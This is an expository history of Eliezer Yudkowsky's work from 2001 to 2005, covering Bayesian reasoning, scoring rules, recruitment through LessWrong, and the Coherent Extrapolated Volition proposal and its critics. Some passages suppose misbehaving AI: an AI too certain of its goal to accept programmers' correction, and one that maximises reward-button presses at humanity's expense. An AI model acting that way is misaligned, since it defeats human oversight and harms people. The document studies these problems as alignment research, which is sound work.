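Later research found a real but smaller benefit. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined results from 35 articles and estimated that about 4 per cent of people solve such problems when they see probabilities and about 24 per cent when they see natural frequencies. Visual aids helped with both formats, which supports Yudkowsky's decision to include pictures. About three-quarters of people still fail with the better wording. Yudkowsky did not expect wording to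 be enough either, and thought even a success rate of around half was too low for real patients. He also complained that people rapidly forget Bayesian methods after a lesson, and he wanted his to last. These experiments usually don't measure that, and solving one well-worded problem is little evidence that someone will reason better a month later.

### Probability as a standard for an AI

Yudkowsky thought probability was more than a way to read medical tests, which helps explain why an AI researcher would spend time on all this. He gave his reasons in *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, an essay from October 2008. As in his other recollections from that autumn, he was reconstructing his earlier thinking.

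Yudkowsky had used Bayes' theorem before he knew there was any dispute about it. Someone gave him a puzzle in which a mathematician says that she has two children and that at least one is a boy, and asked him for the probability that both are boys. The expected answer was one in three. Yudkowsky answered one in two, because a mother with one of each could just as easily have said that at least one was a girl. (If someone had asked her whether she had at least one boy and she had said yes, one in three would be right.) But at that stage he thought of the theorem as "a tool rather than a law". In 2001 he was collecting clever techniques for building an AI, and he saw the theorem as one of them.

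He then discovered the psychology of judgement, in which researchers such as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman compared people's guesses with the answers probability theory gives. Emil Gilliam, the reader who had questioned his AI design, bought him the standard collection of papers. A comment on the original post of *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, evidently by Gilliam, helps date the gift. The writer recalled being annoyed in 2002 and 2003 by Yudkowsky's joke that nothing offline was worth reading, and deciding to make the book his donation to the institute.

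*Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, was the decisive influence on Yudkowsky. Jaynes solved problems in several ways to show that every legitimate method gave the same answer. When other people had reached a different answer, he found the step where they had gone wrong. Yudkowsky concluded that the laws of probability were "The Rules, inviolable on pain of paradox". A mind might have to approximate them, because exact calculation takes too much computing power, but every departure would make its results worse.

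Yudkowsky wanted the same standard for Friendly AI. When he asked other would-be builders of AI how they would make it Friendly, they often made up a plan on the spot, and no two plans agreed. Each person could say only that they did not see why their plan would fail. He decided that his own designs were no better. He would now accept a design only if he understood the problem well enough to see that there was no other way to solve it. He recalled that none of his old theories came close, so he "threw them out the window" and began to study probability and decision theory, hoping to extend them to a mind that reasons about and changes itself.

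*Levels of Organization* would fail this test because it describes how the layers of a mind might reconcile a flat triangle with a solid light bulb, but gives no mathematical standard for when they have done so correctly. Its central claim could still be true, since a mind could have many specialised parts and still have to obey one law of evidence, much as engines of every design have to obey the laws of thermodynamics. The law specifies what good reasoning would achieve, but not how to build something that achieves it.

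The correctable goal system of 2001 illustrates both the uses and the limits of the theorem. Suppose, in an example invented for this report, that an AI is 90 per cent confident (odds of 9 to 1) that it has understood a goal correctly. A programmer then objects, and the AI judges that such an objection is 20 times likelier if the goal is wrong than if it is right. The odds become 9 to 20, so the AI's confidence falls to 9/29, or about 31 per cent, which gives it good reason to stop and ask.

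The same arithmetic shows how correction can fail. An AI that starts out certain of its goal will stay certain, because no finite likelihood ratio can change a probability of 100 per cent. An AI that thinks programmers object to good goals as often as to bad ones will learn nothing from an objection, just as a doctor learns nothing from the random light. The AI can use Bayes' theorem to apply the number 20 but not to find it, so the theorem does not fill the gap in the 2001 design.

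Readers of the 2008 essay also challenged the idea of inviolable rules. Larry D'Anna wrote that the opening chapters of Jaynes's book were full of technical mistakes. Jaynes used Cox's theorem to derive probability from basic requirements on reasoning, but D'Anna knew of no full statement of the theorem that came close to justifying Yudkowsky's description. Another reader had just given a talk on a method for predicting what newly sequenced genes do, and pointed out that its designers had left out a dependence that was hard to compute. He argued that an approximate answer you can calculate is better than a perfect one you can't. Yudkowsky had already allowed for approximation, so this objection mostly affects how much practical guidance the ideal gives.

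Will Pearson objected more fundamentally that probability theory assumes an observer whose calculations have no effect on the world. An AI's calculations do have effects, and he imagined an AI that vaporised the oceans merely by trying to work out how to deal with humanity. Another reader replied that an agent still needs accurate beliefs to act well. That is true, but it doesn't answer Pearson's objection, because an agent can't use a theory of evidence alone to decide how much thinking is worthwhile. Yudkowsky also decided to study decision theory, which was at least a step towards addressing that question.

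### From a planned book to LessWrong

Recruitment is the motive best supported by evidence from 2003 itself. On 30 April that year, Yudkowsky posted an update about the institute to SL4. According to Timelines, he wrote that it needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to catch the programmers' attention with a book on "the underlying theory and specific human practice of rationality".

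It is reasonable to infer that Yudkowsky wrote the tutorial for the same people, although the update concerned a book and Timelines dates the tutorial only to the year. The institute could barely pay one researcher, so it was unlikely to attract exceptional programmers with salaries, and free writing that such people enjoyed was a cheap way to find them. The tutorial would also have helped with selection, since anyone who worked through it for pleasure had some of the habits he was looking for.

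The sequel, *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, came out in January 2005. It assumes the reader knows the arithmetic and discusses what it means to understand something. It opens with a story about physics students who find that a metal plate beside a radiator is cool on the near side and warm on the far side. They suggest air currents or odd patterns in the metal, but their teacher turned the plate round before they came in. Their physics vocabulary could "explain" an impossible arrangement as easily as a real one, so they learned nothing about heat by using it.

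Yudkowsky turned this into mathematics by asking how to score a prediction. Suppose a light flashes red half the time, blue 30 per cent of the time and green 20 per cent. If players earn whatever they bet on the colour that comes up, they do best by putting everything on red, and their bets no longer show what they believe. A good scoring rule should reward them for stating their true probabilities. Yudkowsky also required the total score to be the same whether the judge scores two flashes separately or together. Someone who gives green 60 per cent and then, after seeing green, gives blue 25 per cent has given the pair 15 per cent. Because the two probabilities are multiplied but the two scores are added, the score has to be a logarithm of the probability. Under this rule, a theory that spreads probability over every possible outcome can never score well, and one that gives a very low probability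 to what actually happens scores terribly.

In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers on a new blog, Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote the essays known as the Sequences. He still meant to produce a book. In *Penguicon & Blook*, he planned to finish the long series on rationality first, then a series on the future of technology, with a deadline of August 2008 for the second. The essays became the first material for LessWrong, a community site he launched in February 2009 according to Timelines, or early March according to the EA Forum. The essays came out as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in March 2015, almost twelve years after the update to SL4.

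By then the idea had brought in recruits, though more through the website than through any book. The institute wrote in 2009 that LessWrong was "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. Yudkowsky later credited the essays with the institute's growth. He said he had spent years failing to get other people involved before he realised that he had to explain the basics first, and that once he did, the institute grew faster and attracted more interesting people. His purpose was now broader than in the 2003 update, because he wanted supporters who could follow the case for the work as well as programmers who could do it.

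The growth had other causes too. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 in donations in the winter of 2005–06, and the institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006, six months before Overcoming Bias began. The essays probably did more to recruit researchers than to raise the early money.

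## How did this work lead to Collective Volition in 2004?

In May 2004 the Singularity Institute told supporters in its first bulletin that the framework for its seed AI was nearly complete. The framework derived from *Levels of Organization*, though the institute called it much more comprehensive. The theory of Friendliness still needed a lot of work, and the institute would not build anything without it. Its policy was not to start a project that might endanger humanity's survival until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity.

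The institute now had a small staff. In March it announced Tyler Emerson, whose field was non-profit management and fundraising, as executive director. Yudkowsky had wanted to fill that post a year earlier. Michael Anissimov, a volunteer for two years, became advocacy director in April. The team that was to write the AI had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky, and finding more was a top priority.

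The bulletin sent candidates to a web page called "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer". There Yudkowsky warned that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. He also wrote that the team would probably work in Java, and later explained that he had wanted a fast, well-tested language other than C++ and had expected to start coding within a few years. The page probably discouraged some people who could have helped. Several readers said it had convinced them that they could be of no use, and the institute later learned that more than one brilliant person had not made contact because they feared they weren't good enough.

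Money was still short. For March and April the institute listed $8,600 in single gifts, $7,000 of it from Edwin Evans, and five donors who together gave $280 a month. It was also looking for major donors to match other people's gifts up to $10,000, and Jason Joachim had pledged the first $2,000. All of this matching drive's money would go toward what the institute called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. If the drive met its goal, it would raise $20,000, less than the $24,000 Yudkowsky had said in 2002 he could survive on.

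### The part of the problem it addressed

Nobody can prove that an AI will be good for humanity without first defining what that means. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a definition that same month. He originally called the paper "Collective Volition", according to Timelines, and the institute announced it on its website in August.

Yudkowsky divided Friendly AI into three problems. The first was keeping a precisely specified goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself, which he thought relatively straightforward in theory. The second was choosing something good for the AI to do. The third, which he considered the hardest, was finding a way to specify goals that does not accidentally wipe out humanity. For example, an AI that valued presses of a reward button might fill the solar system with ever-larger numbers recording its total reward.

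Collective Volition answers only the second problem. Yudkowsky compared it to explaining why you want to fly to London, which is much easier than explaining a Boeing 747. He was too optimistic about keeping goals fixed. Eight years later, in November 2012, the institute held the first of a series of workshops on logic, probability and reflection, the study of systems that reason about themselves.

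### Fred and the diamond

Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky described asking for box A as Fred's decision and having box B as his "volition", because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who knows where it is and gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

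Extrapolating a volition means working out what a person would want under better conditions. In the case of the boxes, Fred needs to learn only one fact. But if he were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers, he would need years of education to decide what the code of a Friendly AI should look like, and he would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Some of his present wishes would still apply. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

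Yudkowsky proposed that the AI build a model of each person's mind and estimate how the person's wishes would change in four ways:

- The person knows more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- The person thinks faster or better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear.
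- The person is more like the person they wish they were. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded he would be horrified at the plan, so the AI would not count the killing as part of his volition.
- The person has "grown up farther together" with everyone else. People change each other's minds, so the AI should not model each of them as if they made their decisions alone in a padded cell.

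The case of Steve is much more contentious than the case of the diamond. Fred only lacks a fact about the boxes in the diamond case, but here he has two conflicting attitudes to killing. The AI follows the one he would endorse on reflection. If he admired revenge and wished he were better at it, the same procedure could favour the murder.

### When the AI would act

Three measures tell the AI how far to trust an extrapolation. Yudkowsky called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

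Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only that you have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, you would refuse a banana if you had one and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree, at a medium distance you would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance you would find the result incomprehensible.

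The AI would then compare the extrapolations of everyone alive and act where they cohere, meaning that many people strongly want the same thing and few strongly oppose it. Unlike in a majority vote, strength and clarity count, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Where wishes diverge, the AI is supposed to keep options open and let people decide. Yudkowsky, quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent extrapolated volition*, explained that the AI should act on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree, and that "coherent" does not mean all of them have to.

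The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. For example, Yudkowsky thought that if our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand, this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the whole extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

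Yudkowsky meant all this as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure mainly for finding out what procedure people would want instead. Humanity's extrapolated volition might choose a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI. The programmers would therefore need to produce only a satisfactory starting point, rather than design the permanent government of the world.

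Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky saw that his rules conflicted with this aim, because people may be unable to replace a bad first procedure if every change needs broad agreement. He decided that a strong enough win might have to be able to rewrite the whole procedure, and that his rules about agreement belonged mostly to a later stage, if anywhere. He left both versions in the paper and warned, "I may scrap coherent extrapolated volition entirely in 2005". The paper therefore has no settled rule for the most important decision, which is whether to replace the procedure.

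### What changed from the 2001 design

Yudkowsky still assumed that programmers would get values wrong and that the AI must be able to recover from their mistakes. His 2001 design had no clear standard for judging whether a correction was right. "Collective Volition" provided one by treating a goal as wrong if humanity would reject it after learning more and thinking longer.

Yudkowsky dropped the programmers' intentions as the source of the AI's values. He also dropped the requirement that those values be a form of altruism. Under Collective Volition, the AI would be altruistic only to the extent that people's extrapolated wishes were.

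The change was meant to stop a few programmers from fixing the values of the future. Yudkowsky called them "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He also objected to short lists of moral principles on practical grounds, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives. An AI that perfectly followed ten commandments would ignore everything the list left out, and might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. The institute made a similar case to the public that summer with "3 Laws Unsafe", a website timed for the release of the film *I, Robot*. The site criticised Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the best-known fictional rules for keeping robots safe.

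A fixed list would also prevent moral progress. Yudkowsky pointed out that slavery once seemed normal to many people and that something we accept today may look as bad to our descendants.

Yudkowsky tested his own fairness by imagining a team of al-Qaeda programmers, competent, cautious and afraid of making a mistake, who ask themselves what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. They would do better to tell him to consult a wiser version of himself and to include the whole world, Muslims among them. Yudkowsky concluded that he should take the advice he would want the programmers to take. The argument is good for people who suspect they may be wrong, but it gives a confident believer no reason to share power.

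### Would people agree, and could anyone check?

Yudkowsky feared that people would find Collective Volition too much fun to argue about, so he banned speculation on SL4 about what it would decide unless the writer had donated to the institute. Anyone could still point out problems without donating. A $10 donation bought 48 hours of speculation, and $1,000 bought a pass until the Singularity.

The most obvious problem is that people's extrapolated wishes might conflict. Yudkowsky expected some disputes to disappear because they rest on factual errors or poor reasoning. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while the goodwill of a Gandhi or a Martin Luther King adds up because it extends to everyone. If nothing coherent emerged, then humanity would not want anything in the required sense, and the AI should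 stop.

People's extrapolated volitions could also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky considered a world in which only 20 per cent of people turn out to be kind when their volitions are extrapolated. The other 80 per cent might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing by it. He called this "a real possibility". Christian Rovner was uncomfortable that the design did not rule it out. Yudkowsky replied that writing in a bill of rights would amount to taking over the world, and that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong.

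Rovner wanted minorities to have power at least over themselves. Yudkowsky answered that a collective procedure can later hand control to individuals, while a procedure that starts with individuals can never return it to the collective. He also argued that starting with individuals would commit the AI to strange results from the outset. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an ordinary adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn it into something else. This is a fair argument against pure individualism, but it does not show that a collective procedure would ever hand control to individuals.

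A second difficulty is whether anyone could carry out the calculation. Yudkowsky accepted that no one can predict a person perfectly, and hoped that rough predictions of whole populations would be enough. The AI might be 99 per cent confident, for example, that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to something. But a very detailed model of a person might be conscious, and a ban on such models could bias the results or prevent the extrapolation from starting. Yudkowsky deferred this problem, writing "Ask me again about this problem in a year."

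Checking the result is no easier. Yudkowsky suggested that a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he acknowledged that an American from 1800 would be horrified by much of the year 2000, including some of the improvements, and that a good future would probably horrify us too. The Last Judge could stop an obvious catastrophe but often couldn't tell moral progress from a subtle failure. Yudkowsky left open whether the finished theory would require one.

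The designers would still have a great deal of power. They would decide that living humans count at the start and chimpanzees do not, and they would define what it means to know more or to be a better person. Yudkowsky admitted that different reasonable definitions might lead to different permanent outcomes. If the first attempt failed, he would allow the programmers about three tries in all, which he calculated as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. That figure includes only the choice among finished designs, not the choices that go into each one.

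Later work illustrates how much those choices matter. In *Parliamentarian CEV*, a version of the proposal, the extrapolated people bargain as if through delegates in a parliament. According to *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, this version gives a lot of extra influence to anyone who values hurting others for its own sake, and nobody noticed the problem for many years. Such a person can demand concessions in return for holding back. In 2023, Yudkowsky added a description of the flaw to his own account of the proposal.

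### Hibbard's second critique

In December 2005, Bill Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) called the new theory an improvement, because it no longer relied on the undefined words he had complained about in 2003. But Hibbard thought it would probably have no effect on the future. If people's wishes did not converge, the institute's AI would shut down, and nothing would stop Google, IBM or the US Department of Defense from building another kind. If the institute somehow built its AI first, he expected the government to take over the project, and he cited George Davida, a computer scientist whose work on encryption the government had tried to suppress in 1977.

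The point about shutting down was his best, because Yudkowsky's paper has no plan for that case beyond trying another version.

Hibbard also repeated his 2003 question about what values would guide the AI while it was still learning. The paper does not describe how to train the AI, so the objection stands, although Yudkowsky had said he was leaving out the technical side.

Hibbard saw Collective Volition as close to his own proposal, because an AI that maximised long-term human happiness would also have to extrapolate. But Hibbard's AI predicts which actions will make people happy, while Yudkowsky's predicts what people would want it to aim for, which might not be happiness.

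He found Yudkowsky inconsistent about human emotions. Yudkowsky expected a rival AI to mistake tiny smiley faces for happy people, yet assumed that his own AI would understand when humanity screamed. But the smiley-face objection, like the 2003 objection about mannequins, does not depend on the AI being confused.

Hibbard's last objection was to the institute's plan to prove that an AI's main goal would never change. He cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He added the physicist Roger Penrose's disputed argument that a machine based on such a system must be less capable than a human. Gödel's theorem alone does not rule out the proof the institute wanted, because such a system can still prove many particular truths. But the system cannot prove its own consistency, which is a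 problem for an AI that has to trust its own reasoning.

### Its later standing

Yudkowsky kept the idea in 2005 but came to reserve it for a late stage. His page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, last updated in August 2023, recommends the idea only for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets. The builders of a first advanced AI would be unlikely to have that confidence, so by this standard the idea is a poor choice for them.

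Some critics think the goal needs much more study before anyone gets that far. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* examines the family of proposals in which a ruling AI takes its goal from the world's population. One commenter accepted most of the argument but doubted that such analysis was important, and thought a pause in AI development was too unlikely to be worth considering. The author replied that anyone who accepted the argument should also accept that the analysis mattered.
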